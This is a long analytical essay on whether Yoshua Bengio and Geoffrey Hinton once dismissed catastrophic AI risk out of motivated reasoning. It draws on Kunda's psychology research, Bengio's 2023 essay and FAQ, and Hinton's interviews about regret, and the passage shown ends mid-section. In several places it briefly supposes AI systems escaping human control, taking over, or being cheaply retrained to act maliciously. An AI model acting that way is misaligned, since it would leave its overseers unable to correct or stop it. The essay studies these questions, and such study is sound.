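# Motivated reasoning in AI researchers' earlier dismissal of catastrophic risk: what Bengio and Hinton say about themselves, and what follows for trusting experts

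## Who changed their minds, and what motivated reasoning is

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are computer scientists who helped invent deep learning, which builds AI by training large neural networks on data instead of writing rules by hand. Most AI systems that people now use, including chatbots, rely on it. For most of their careers, neither man made the dangers of AI a public cause. In 2023 both began to warn of catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic, or causes human extinction. People might misuse AI, or lose control of it, so that it pursues aims nobody can correct or stop.

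Bengio also gave a psychological explanation for his earlier neglect of the subject, which scientists rarely do. He said he had wanted to keep seeing his work as good. Hinton has voiced regrets too, but of a different kind. Some people now cite such admissions as a reason to discount researchers who still dismiss catastrophic risk as unreal or too distant to matter for present work. Others suspect the researchers who warn of the risk of motivated reasoning as well.

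### The laureates and the events of 2023

Hinton began working on neural networks in 1972 as a graduate student in Edinburgh (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, Fortune). In 2013 Google paid $44 million for a company he had founded with two of his students, and he went to work for Google. Bengio started in research in 1986 and made his career at the University of Montreal. He looked for a few simple principles that might explain intelligence, much as physicists look for laws. His work on "attention", a technique that lets a network weigh which parts of its input matter most, contributed to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

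Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook. LeCun did not come to share their alarm. All three know the field about as well as anyone alive and watched the same systems improve, so we can't explain their disagreement by saying that only one side understands neural networks.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed it. Hinton did not, but in a New York Times interview published on 1 May 2023, he said that he was leaving Google to speak freely and that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether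 they can control it". At the end of May, Bengio and Hinton, but not LeCun, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The following day the BBC claimed in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He had not said that, and in August 2023 he explained what he had meant, and why he thought he had been slow to worry, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

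The whole change, from ChatGPT's release to the essay, took about nine months. Public evidence about what AI could do also changed a great deal in that time, so the timing doesn't help us separate psychological causes from the effect of new evidence when explaining why the two men changed their minds, or why they hadn't done so earlier.

### Wanting to be right and wanting an answer

Most later researchers start from the account of motivated reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990). By motivation she means any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She divides these wishes into accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct answer, whatever it may be, and directional goals, where a person wants one particular answer.

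Suppose two people read the same argument that advanced AI might escape human control. One has to bet money on the question and doesn't care which answer is true. The other has spent thirty years building the technology. The second reader may want the truth as much as the first, but he also has a personal stake in what the answer is.

Psychologists usually create accuracy goals in the laboratory by telling subjects that they will have to justify their judgements to someone. In the experiments that Kunda reviewed, such subjects relied less on first impressions and, when marking essays, less on ethnic stereotypes. Philip Tetlock found that expecting to justify a judgement helped only if subjects heard about it before they saw the evidence, not after. In another experiment, by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, subjects who expected to defend their predictions thought harder but also gave more weight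 to irrelevant information.

Kunda counts both kinds of goal as motivation. In common usage, "motivated reasoning" covers only the directional kind, in which people steer their reasoning, usually without noticing, towards a conclusion they want to be true.

On Kunda's account, a person who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. He searches his memory for facts and rules that support it, and he may combine them into new theories. If the case holds together, he believes the conclusion. If he cannot build one, he accepts the answer he did not want. He therefore does not simply believe what suits him, a point that *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning* (Epley and Gilovich, 2016) also stresses. But he does not notice that his wish has guided the search. With a different wish he would have remembered different things, and he might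 have built an equally respectable case for the opposite view. Kunda calls this state of mind the "illusion of objectivity", a term borrowed from earlier researchers.

Kunda has some direct evidence for the biased search. Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong led some students to think introversion was desirable and others to think extraversion was, then asked them to recall their own behaviour. Students led to favour introversion recalled introverted memories sooner, and recalled more of them. But extraverts still saw themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had been led to favour.

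An older experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith suggests how large the effect is. People who had done a dull task rated it at about −0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5. Those whom the experimenters had first induced to describe the task as very enjoyable rated it at 1.35, a shift in the convenient direction but far short of what they had said.

A researcher in, say, 2018 who wanted to believe that his work was good for the world could make a presentable case using only true statements. AI systems were inept by human standards, many experts thought human-level AI was decades away, and AI had real benefits in medicine. A colleague with no stake in the matter could have made the same case. If Kunda is right, motivated reasoning among competent people normally looks like this, so the text of an argument may not show whether the person making it wanted the conclusion.

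Careful thought offers less protection against bias than one would hope. Ellen Berscheid and colleagues had subjects watch a recorded discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. Subjects paid more attention to the prospective date, remembered more about that person, and liked them better than the other two. The extra attention did not account for the extra liking. Kunda thinks the subjects wanted both to judge their date accurately and to like them, and that this made them both thorough and biased. An expert's diligence may likewise fail to cancel the expert's wishes. But these subjects were judging strangers over a short time, which is very different from a scientist forming a view of his own field over decades, among colleagues whose work includes criticising one another.

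### The saliva test

Two years after Kunda's review, Peter Ditto and David Lopez published *Motivated Skepticism*, which contains the experiment people most often use to show the mechanism. The psychologist Dan Gilbert described it in a newspaper column that is preserved in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

Ditto and Lopez told subjects that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each subject put a drop of saliva on a test strip and watched to see whether it turned green. Some were told beforehand that green meant they had the deficiency, others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same evidence, but it was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. Subjects who were hoping for green waited a lot longer before they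 accepted the result.

They may all have read the strip correctly, but their wish affected when they stopped looking. Someone who stops inquiring when the news is good and continues when it is bad will, over the years, collect evidence that is lopsided even though every item is genuine.

The subjects who waited may only have been sensible. Most people who feel well have good reason to think they are well, so a strip that indicates illness is surprising as well as unwelcome, and surprising results deserve a second look. Kunda relates that psychologists in the 1970s raised this kind of objection against the whole literature. For any experiment that seemed to show people believing what they wished, a critic could argue that they had merely reasoned from what they already expected. Waiting times alone cannot rule out that explanation. The same two researchers also had subjects judge a student's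 intelligence from unflattering information, turning over one card at a time. Subjects who liked the student kept turning cards in search of something favorable, while those who disliked the student soon stopped. The objection is weaker here, since disliking someone is not much of a reason to expect them to be unintelligent.

Kunda's better answer comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with their beliefs. After hundreds of experiments, psychologists concluded that this discomfort arises when people freely do something with foreseeable bad consequences, because it threatens their view of themselves as decent and intelligent. They then change their opinions to make the act look better. But if experimenters give them another way to feel good about themselves, their opinions don't shift. This is hard to explain if people are simply inferring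 their opinions from what they already knew, so the wish to think well of themselves seems to have an effect of its own.

Bengio names the same wish in his own case, the wish to be a good person doing useful work. He writes in his essay that when ChatGPT appeared, his immediate reaction was to look for its failures, which resembles how people behaved in the saliva test. But a good referee does that with any surprising claim. To learn whether a wish was involved, we would need to know how hard he had looked for failures in the arguments that reassured him, and nobody measured that.

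Thirty-five years after Kunda's review, some questions about motivated reasoning are still open. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) is a review devoted to three of them.

### What motivated reasoning is not

A motivated reasoner believes what he says, which distinguishes him from a liar. A researcher who privately gives disaster a one in ten chance but tells a parliamentary committee that the idea is absurd is lying, whatever his reasons. A motivated reasoner is harder to catch, because there is no private memo that contradicts his testimony. His sincerity is also a poor defence against the charge of motivated reasoning, because the charge already assumes he was sincere.

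Ignorance also differs from motivated reasoning, though the border is less clear. Someone who has never encountered the argument that humans could lose control of AI has not reasoned about it at all. But people can also avoid finding things out. Kunda set aside most studies of that habit because she wanted to explain what people do with information once they have it. Bengio was not simply ignorant of the argument, since he had read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the subject before it came out.

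Honest error is the hardest thing to tell apart from motivated reasoning. People who read the evidence fairly still get things wrong, and forecasts about technology are often wrong. In a March 2023 CBS interview that Prakash quotes, Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. Nothing in that revision suggests that he held the earlier view because he wanted it to be true. A person can also argue himself by dubious means into a conclusion he wants and turn out to be right. Whether a belief is motivated depends on how someone came to hold it, which doesn't settle whether it is true. Showing that researchers had selfish or flattering reasons to dismiss catastrophic risk therefore doesn't by itself show that the risk is real. Calling their earlier view an error also assumes that their later view is correct.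 Anyone who agrees with LeCun will say that Bengio and Hinton had it about right before 2023 and went wrong afterwards.

Finally, journalists in 2023 tended not to distinguish any of the above from regret, which is an attitude to what one has done or helped to bring about. People can regret a decision that was entirely reasonable when they made it, as a driver may who was going slowly and still hit a child. They can also admit to years of wishful thinking and regret very little. When Hinton spoke to the New York Times about his life's work, he was talking about how bad actors might use it, not explaining how he used to think.

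Bengio's claim, by contrast, is about what caused his own past beliefs. He is better placed than anyone to know those causes, but perhaps also the most likely to get them wrong. Most people cannot judge the technical arguments about AI themselves, so they have to rely on experts. Those experts have wishes too. Some have a company or a life's work to protect, while others have built careers and reputations on warning about the risk. If two leading researchers misjudged a risk for years, and one of them partly blames what he wanted to be true, what should an outsider conclude about the researchers who speak with confidence today?

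## Bengio's account of why he looked away

Bengio published an essay on 12 August 2023 to explain what had gone on in his mind that spring, because he thought journalists had got it wrong. He also wanted to understand why leading AI researchers, whom he considers rational people with humane values, disagree so strongly about catastrophic risk. He hoped that examining himself honestly would help explain the disagreement.

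### The "lost" headline

A BBC headline claimed that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio denies saying this to the BBC or anyone else. He says he told them that the situation is emotionally hard for people inside the field, especially those who, like him, have built their careers and identities around bringing something good to society. He was changing his mind about whether his work, which he describes as racing to bring AI to human-level intelligence, fitted his values.

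Other journalists who wrote up the same BBC interview did quote Bengio using the word "lost". Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, and Reynolds, in *'I feel lost'*, both give his remark about emotional difficulty, followed by "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". Neither quotes him saying he felt lost over his life's work. Pringle made that connection herself, writing that he was questioning his life's work and no longer had a clear sense of direction or identity.

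If Bengio is denying the whole headline, he is right on this evidence. If he means that he never called himself lost, the press reports contradict him, but they all draw on one BBC interview, so they don't confirm each other. He doesn't mention the shorter sentence in his essay or explain what he meant by it.

Pringle and Reynolds also both end the first quotation at the words about people who are "inside" the sector. In Bengio's version, he goes on in the same sentence to name his stake, which was a career and an identity. Without that, the news stories present a man with regrets. Landymore, in *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*, reports that Bengio told the BBC he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had known how fast AI would develop. That comes close to regret, but a man can say it about any forecast that turned out wrong, and it doesn't explain why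 he made the forecast.

### What he knew before 2023

Bengio writes that for most of his career he didn't think about the harmful uses of his research, because its results were so far from human abilities and the work was purely academic. He now calls this "wrong and short-sighted".

About ten years before the essay, companies began to deploy deep learning widely, and Bengio began thinking much more about its effects on society. He worked on applying AI to drug discovery and to fighting climate change. He started discussions with social scientists that led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017–18, and from 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. He wanted regulations against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

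Bengio took ethics seriously, but the harms he worked on were ones that governments could deal with while he carried on with his research. Loss of control of AI was more threatening to him because it raised the question of whether he should be doing that research. He may have divided his attention this way to protect his self-image, or simply because he dealt with the most immediate problems first.

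In an autumn 2023 interview, later released as Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Bengio told the journalist Garrison Lovely that he had first heard of the risk about a decade earlier. He had supervised the master's degree of David Krueger, who was very worried about it, but had not paid much attention himself. Hardly anyone else in machine learning did either. Bengio guessed, with a laugh, that 0.1% of researchers used to take an interest and that perhaps 5% did by 2023. A scientist can ignore a question because nearly all his colleagues do, without any particular wish to avoid it.

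Bengio then reviewed Russell's book, *Human Compatible*, before publication. Russell argues that an AI system that doesn't do what people intend could endanger humanity if people lose control of it. Bengio says he followed the reasoning but hadn't really taken in "what it meant emotionally for me and my own career". He still believed that AI research was on a good course. He thought existential risk was worth some attention but would matter only in a distant future. He continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" on misuse and catastrophe.

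Bengio accepted that Russell's argument had some force, and he doesn't claim to have found a mistake in it. But he treated the danger as far off and changed nothing about his daily work. That may be a reasonable response to a remote danger, but it may also be a way to avoid thinking about it. The word "somehow" suggests that when he wrote the essay, Bengio was not sure how he had set the argument aside.

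### From centuries to 5–20 years

When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio looked for failures and found some odd cases in which it produced incoherent text. He took them as a sign that the system was still far from what psychologists call "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. His own research programme aimed to give neural networks those abilities. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. ChatGPT had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4 then did visibly better.

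Bengio thought GPT-4's makers had probably changed little in the basic design and had mostly added computing power, training time and data. Yet he had argued in his papers that such systems lacked ingredients needed for reasoning. He had also spent more than two years on a new training method that might supply what was missing. If scale had closed part of the gap and a method like his could close the rest, human-level AI might not be far off. He cut his estimate of how long it would take from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

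Bengio's numbers vary a little between his writings. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the same range for superhuman AI, 5 to 20 years, but with 95% confidence, and gives his old range as 20 to 100 years. These are informed judgements that he doesn't derive from a model, but they show how far he moved. The two ranges overlap only at 20 years, so within months he had shifted nearly all his confidence from the old range to the new one. Counting from August 2023, the new range runs from 2028 to 2043.

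Other worries followed. In the essay, Bengio took up an argument Hinton had made in a talk in May, that once machines match human intelligence they will soon exceed it, because computers can pass on what they have learned far faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits a second. But Bengio told TIME later that August that he and Hinton had reached similar conclusions without talking to each other. He also realised that someone could use a little extra training to turn a harmless chatbot into a malicious one at almost no cost. When he read more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

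In the interview with Obsolete, Bengio compared the final step to adding one and one. Russell had convinced him that AI would be hard to control, and he now thought powerful AI might arrive within years. Either belief is fairly comfortable without the other, because people can put off the control problem if powerful AI is a century away, and they can welcome powerful AI if they know how to control it.

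### His reasons, in two lists

Bengio doesn't separate his reasons for dismissal by kind, but they fall into two groups. Some are about evidence, and he gives them as beliefs that he held at the time and that many colleagues still hold:

- Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away.
- The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent next to people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them.
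- Society would gain a great deal from AI well before it became dangerous.
- AI that far in the future would probably work quite differently from current systems, so it was hard to design safety mechanisms for it.

The others are about motives. Most of them come later in the essay, where he explains why it is hard to change one's mind on this subject:

- Researchers like him had built careers and identities on the idea of doing something useful.
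- Most people want to see themselves as good, and this self-image gives them the energy to keep working.
- It is painful to think that one may have contributed to something greatly destructive.
- Reassuring arguments offer an escape from that pain.

The same thought can appear on both lists. The obvious reassuring arguments in this case are that human-level AI is distant and that AI systems are weak. Someone may believe that human-level AI is a century away because the evidence points there, feel relieved, and never check again. Sorting Bengio's reasons therefore can't show how much each kind influenced him.

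The evidential reasons also depend heavily on the timeline. Bengio pictured future AI as very different from current systems because he thought it was so far away, and once he expected it sooner, safety work no longer looked premature. In the *FAQ*, he considers a sceptic who asks whether anyone could have worked out rules for airplane safety before the Wright brothers flew, and admits that he used to think exactly this way. Part of his reply depends on ChatGPT and GPT-4, which he could not have foreseen. But he also makes two points that he could have made in 2019: people proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s without knowing what form the technology would take, and governments take a long time to adapt. His failure to look for objections to a convenient argument is what Kunda's theory would predict, though a busy researcher with no strong feelings about safety would probably not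 have looked for them either.

Neither list includes money. Bengio had advised Microsoft and collaborated with IBM, as Pringle notes. But he stayed at his university while most of his peers left for better-paid jobs, and he told TIME that he was "really an academic at heart". When an interviewer asked why he had never joined a major AI company, he answered that having a mission he felt good about had been crucial to him. If that is right, his stake was in feeling good about his work. No disclosure form would have recorded that stake, and a professor on a public salary can have it as much as the head of a company.

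### How far he applies it to himself

In the essay's passage on motives, Bengio writes almost entirely in the first person plural. He says that "most of us" want to see ourselves as good, and that human nature will lead "us" to brush painful thoughts aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He never says that he dismissed catastrophic risk because he wanted to think well of his work. Readers have to infer that by combining this passage with the earlier one about looking the other way.

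Bengio makes some admissions in the first person singular, but they concern the present. He says that cognitive biases are probably still affecting his thinking, and that on some days he wishes he could push the frightening thoughts away or be as he was before 2023. He also writes that people in general are prone to this bias, that he is no exception, and that he once looked away, but he leaves the reader to infer that the bias was the reason.

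A couple of weeks later he told TIME that changing his mind was like believing he had acted well all his life and then learning that he had been building a bomb that would kill everyone. This shows how much he had to lose by accepting the risk. But he was describing the pain of changing his mind, and people can suffer greatly from bad news without having tried to avoid it.

He was more direct that autumn. Speaking to Obsolete about the years before 2023, he gave the usual reasons, that the danger was a long way off and the benefits would come first. He then said that he, like many people, "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable". He was describing a wish of his own at the time, though he prefaced the remark with "I think".

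Bengio used the term "motivated cognition" in an interview with Goldman (2026), published in Fortune that January as *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. He was describing leading AI companies, whose staff he thinks are under pressure to see their work as beneficial. He said psychologists use the term for this, and that people don't "even allow certain thoughts to arise" if those thoughts threaten their idea of who they are. Goldman then reports, in her own words, that Bengio had experienced his own research in this way. She next quotes him as saying "Until it kind of exploded in my face", when he thought about whether his children would have a future. Bengio is not quoted applying the label to himself, but his words about it exploding make little sense unless he was talking about himself, and there is no good reason to doubt Goldman's paraphrase.

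In the 2023 essay, Bengio wrote about people who have a frightening thought and then brush it aside or argue it away, whereas in 2026 he described to Goldman thoughts that never arise. The newer description doesn't fit his reading of Russell, whose argument he had considered and understood. It fits much better with his admission in the essay that it "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some knowledge might be dangerous, or whether researchers should keep some code to themselves. He may have avoided different questions in different ways. His account of the turning point has also changed. In the essay, the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his timeline, and he then mentions his grandchild, who was 20 months old, as someone he fears for. In the Fortune interview, he says that thinking of his children made him stop looking away.

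In April 2026 he went back to speaking generally. He told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a podcast, that everyone, including academics who work on AI, wants to feel good about their work and will therefore lean towards thinking it beneficial. He also gave a reason he had not given in 2023, which was that people worry little about dangers they can't see, and when they look out of the window they see no robots killing people. He said that people who want to be comfortable can listen only to the reassuring experts, and that "we do it internally as well", meaning that a person may have both worrying and reassuring thoughts and attend to the reassuring ones.

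Bengio's most recent statement on the subject is also his least detailed. In June 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked him whether he regretted his earlier work. He answered that he should have seen "earlier that we were building something that could become extremely powerful", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Pioneer Admits* (2026). He accepts some fault, but he doesn't say that he regrets the work, and he gives no motive.

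The autumn 2023 and January 2026 interviews are thus the best evidence that Bengio sees motivated reasoning in his earlier thinking. He doesn't say in either interview how large a part it played. Anyone who quotes him as admitting that he dismissed the risk because of wishful thinking is treating one of several causes as the only one.

### Doubt on both sides

In 2023, Bengio asked everyone who had taken a strong position, "including myself of course!", to look into the emotions behind their certainty. He thus treated bias as a problem he might still have, not just one that affected people who disagreed with him. He mentions confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, and self-serving bias. He objects both to people who are certain of doom and to people who ridicule the risk as science fiction. He points out that nuclear power and spaceflight were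 once science fiction too.

Bengio explains the disagreement with an analogy from his own field. If several models are trained on the same data, and each is fitted to the single explanation that matches the data best, their predictions will agree where data is plentiful but may completely contradict one another, each with full confidence, where it is scarce. Bengio thinks researchers who have committed themselves to one view of AI's future are in the same position, since nobody has any data about machines smarter than people. He recommends the Bayesian approach of keeping every view that is consistent with facts and logic, including those one dislikes, and combining them.

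In the *FAQ*, Bengio suggests a way to do this. He asks people to give probabilities for four statements, all on the assumption that governments bring in no relevant new regulation. A is that within ten years we will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford. B is that, if so, someone will deliberately give such a system a catastrophic goal. C is that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is that, if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us. The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

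P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming the two are independent. Since nobody knows the right probabilities, Bengio would average the result over many experts' estimates.

One imaginary expert is worried and puts A, B and C at 50% each and D at 60%, which gives a risk of 7.5%. Another is sceptical and puts A at 10%, B and C at 20% each and D at 90%, which gives 0.36%. Their average is about 3.9%. If both adopt it, the worried expert roughly halves her estimate and the sceptic multiplies his by about eleven. Both have been equally humble, but the average is still well above the level that Bengio will tolerate. He told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable to him.

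A sceptic may therefore feel that the invitation to mutual doubt unfairly favours the worried side. If the worried expert's figure comes from fear or group loyalty, averaging the estimates spreads her bias to everyone else. Bengio's requirement that views be consistent with facts and logic would not prevent this, because many forecasts meet that requirement when there is so little data. I don't think the complaint would trouble him much, since he argues separately that uncertainty should favour caution.

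### Szilard and Fermi

For that argument Bengio borrows an observation from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, that being cautious means one thing in scientific inquiry and another in decision-making. His example is the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. In such a reaction, each atom that splits causes others to split, which releases enormous energy. Fermi put the chance at 10%. As Szilard remembered it, both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would happen and taking every necessary precaution.

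Fermi and Szilard could have agreed on the 10% and still disagreed about what to do. Fermi was following a good rule for publishing science, to claim no more than the evidence supports. If he was too cautious, a later experiment would correct him. Szilard was considering what would happen if they acted on either assumption and it proved false. Preparing for a chain reaction that never came would waste some effort, while ignoring one that did come might be disastrous. Bengio accepts both rules, writing that scientists should avoid claims they can't support and that decision-makers should take precautions under uncertainty. People go wrong when they apply Fermi's rule outside science and assume they may ignore a danger because it is unproven.

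Szilard looks wise in this example because chain reactions turned out to be possible. A critic could pick another 10% fear that proved unfounded after people had made large sacrifices to guard against it. There is also no agreed 10% estimate for AI. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his argument doesn't need one, and that when nobody can say whether the chance of something terrible is 0.1%, 1% or 90%, the right course is precaution. This argument is incomplete, since a 90% chance of disaster would justify sacrifices that a 0.1% chance might not. It works best for precautions that require little sacrifice. Bengio seems to see this, for he told Obsolete that regulation was "not so terrible" and would provide a kind of insurance. Precaution can also include building AI. In the same interview, he said he wanted democracies to build their own defensive AI systems in case hostile states ignored the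 rules.

Szilard's rule, which Bengio now recommends, also applies to his own past. In 2019 he thought catastrophe was possible but remote, and he was glad that a few other people were studying AI safety while he got on with his work. By his own account, he did not ask what precautions a small chance of catastrophe called for, or whether his own research should change. The rule would have required him to ask both questions even if his forecast was reasonable on the evidence he had and undistorted by wishful thinking.

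## What Hinton regrets and what he does not

In 2015, a journalist heard a philosopher ask Hinton much the same question that Bengio failed to ask himself in 2019, and Hinton answered it.

### The conversation at the Royal Society

The philosopher was Nick Bostrom of Oxford, whose book *Superintelligence* had argued the year before that machines far cleverer than people might wipe them out. He met Hinton, by then at Google, at a Royal Society conference in London where Hinton had given the keynote. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, recorded the conversation they had as the meeting was breaking up.

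Hinton said he did not expect AI for decades, "No sooner than 2070", and that he was in "the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton replied that political systems would use it "to terrorize people", and that agencies such as America's National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said, with an awkward smile, that he could give the usual arguments but that really "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atom bomb and said that scientists go ahead with anything "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

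Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton said that was like asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but otherwise less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton probably took the phrase about a hopeless camp from Bostrom. Earlier that day Bostrom had complained to another audience member that people fall into two camps. One thinks control is probably hopeless and the other thinks the problem will solve itself, so neither sees any reason to make an effort now. Hinton's pessimism would have let him get on with his work just as easily as the comforting optimism that people usually suspect in AI researchers.

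His forecast was late even for 2015. In a recent poll of AI researchers by Bostrom, the median answer gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2050. But in a few sentences Hinton had named the dangers that people in power will misuse AI and that nobody will be able to control it, the same two he has warned about since 2023.

### What he has said since 2023

In May 2023 the New York Times reported that a part of Hinton regretted his life's work. That was the reporter's paraphrase, and the headline on Prakash's article about the interview left out the words "a part". The Times quoted Hinton as saying that he found it hard to see how anyone could stop bad actors from using AI for bad things, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

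A month later, a New Statesman journalist reminded him of his 2015 forecast and asked whether 2070 had not been soon enough to alarm him. Hinton answered that things that will happen in his children's lifetime matter much more than things that won't, and that this is "just how people are". His answer explains less than it seems to, because someone who was 25 in 2015 will be 80 in 2070. Hinton had given 2070 as the earliest date, not the most likely one.

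Hinton began to distinguish between two kinds of regret in October 2024, on the day he won the Nobel Prize in Physics. According to Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*, he said that one is guilt over doing something you knew you shouldn't have done, and the other is regret over something you would do again in the same circumstances but that may turn out badly. The Independent's *Nobel Prize in Physics awarded to ‘godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton* quotes him saying he would "do the same again", although he feared the result might be systems that "eventually take control".

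He went further that December, in Stockholm for the prize ceremony. Asked what he could have done differently, he said he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner, according to the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). He had always thought that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people, was a long way off, that "we could worry about it later", and that the task for the present was to make the systems more intelligent. He mentioned that Alan Turing had written in the early 1950s about machines overtaking people, and said most people don't think about the problem until it gets close. At a press conference the next day, he repeated that he felt no guilty regret and added, "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier", according to CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024).

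A year later Hinton explained the distinction at greater length to the Chinese media executive Hejuan Zhao (Zhao 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). He defines guilty regret as what people feel when they knew at the time that what they were doing was wrong. He says he has none, because he had thought AI would be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks". With the same knowledge, he would do the same again. He does "regret a bit" that AI is arriving faster than anyone expected, perhaps too fast for people to learn how to live with it. Zhao calls this hindsight regret.

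In January 2026 Hinton told the BBC programme Newsnight, "It makes me very sad that I put my life into developing this stuff". He explained that AI was now extremely dangerous and that people weren't taking the dangers seriously enough. The Indian Express ran *‘They will wipe us out’* under a headline about why he "now regrets his life's work", but the article reports that he does not regret his role and would make the same decisions again.

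In a November 2026 interview with the Guardian, Hinton said of AI, "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it". He also accused several company heads of preferring money to safety. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* reports the same words, but Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* leaves "it might be that" out of its title. This is his gloomiest remark about the technology as a whole, but he was talking about humanity and what might turn out to be true, and he did not say that he should have done something else with his life.

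He was also more hopeful by then than in June 2023, when he told the New Statesman that his intuition was "we're toast". In November 2026 he said his gut feeling was that people were still in control, and that a big effort might succeed. He had told Zhao that for a while he could see no good outcome but now thought he could. He proposed building AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby. He had used the same example in 2015 as the one exception to his rule that the less intelligent don't control the more intelligent. So his regret has not simply grown with his estimate of the danger, and readers cannot judge how likely he thinks a catastrophe is from how sorry he sounds in a given year.

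### Seeing the danger and carrying on

Hinton's two kinds of regret leave out cases where a person is at fault without having known that he was doing wrong. Lawyers call it recklessness when someone knowingly takes a serious risk, and negligence when someone overlooks a danger that a careful person would have noticed. When Hinton says he wishes he had thought about safety earlier, he seems to be admitting to something like negligence, although he counts it as a regret without guilt.

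His 2015 remarks fit recklessness better. He expected governments to terrorise people with AI and doubted that anyone could control a machine cleverer than its makers. He said he continued for the pleasure of discovery, and he seemed to think the respectable reasons were irrelevant. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his statement to Zhao that he wasn't very aware of the risks.

He may have had different years in mind. He published his best-known paper on training neural networks in 1986, and in 2012 he and two students built the network that won over the field. For most of that period there was little to be aware of. The journalist Robert Wright, who interviewed him in 1983, remembers an ebullient man promoting an unorthodox research programme. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), Wright argues that the power of today's language models was only vaguely implicit in that programme,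 and that neither Hinton nor anyone else would grasp this until much later. Hinton's statement to Zhao is fair if he means the 1980s, but much less fair for the roughly eight years he stayed at Google after he spoke to Bostrom.

Saying that he would do the same again with the same knowledge does not help Hinton much either, because someone with the same knowledge and wishes would presumably make the same choice whether or not it was a good one. To defend the choice, he would need to show that what he knew in 2015 justified it. He could argue that if he was right about 2070, there were 55 years left to find a solution, and that he also expected great benefits in medicine and education. He did not make that case to Bostrom, though these may have been among the usual arguments he chose not to give.

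We shouldn't read too much into a short conversation among people waiting for drinks, and Hinton may have been half joking. But when the New Statesman asked him about the forecast eight years later, he did not disown it, and he has continued to say much the same about control.

Hinton in 2015 is a counterexample to the argument that researchers can't really believe AI is dangerous, or they would stop building it. His work would have suggested that he was unworried, but he would have given a bleak and candid answer if asked. His failing also differs from motivated reasoning, since he seems to have kept the uncomfortable belief and done the work anyway. More evidence might have changed Bengio's mind sooner, but it is less clear that it would have changed what Hinton did, because he already accepted the conclusion and found the work irresistible.

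### Did a wish distort his beliefs?

Hinton does report factual mistakes, mainly about timing. He told Zhao that ten years earlier he would have predicted that an AI able to answer any question at the level of a not very good expert was 30 years away. He says it took ten.

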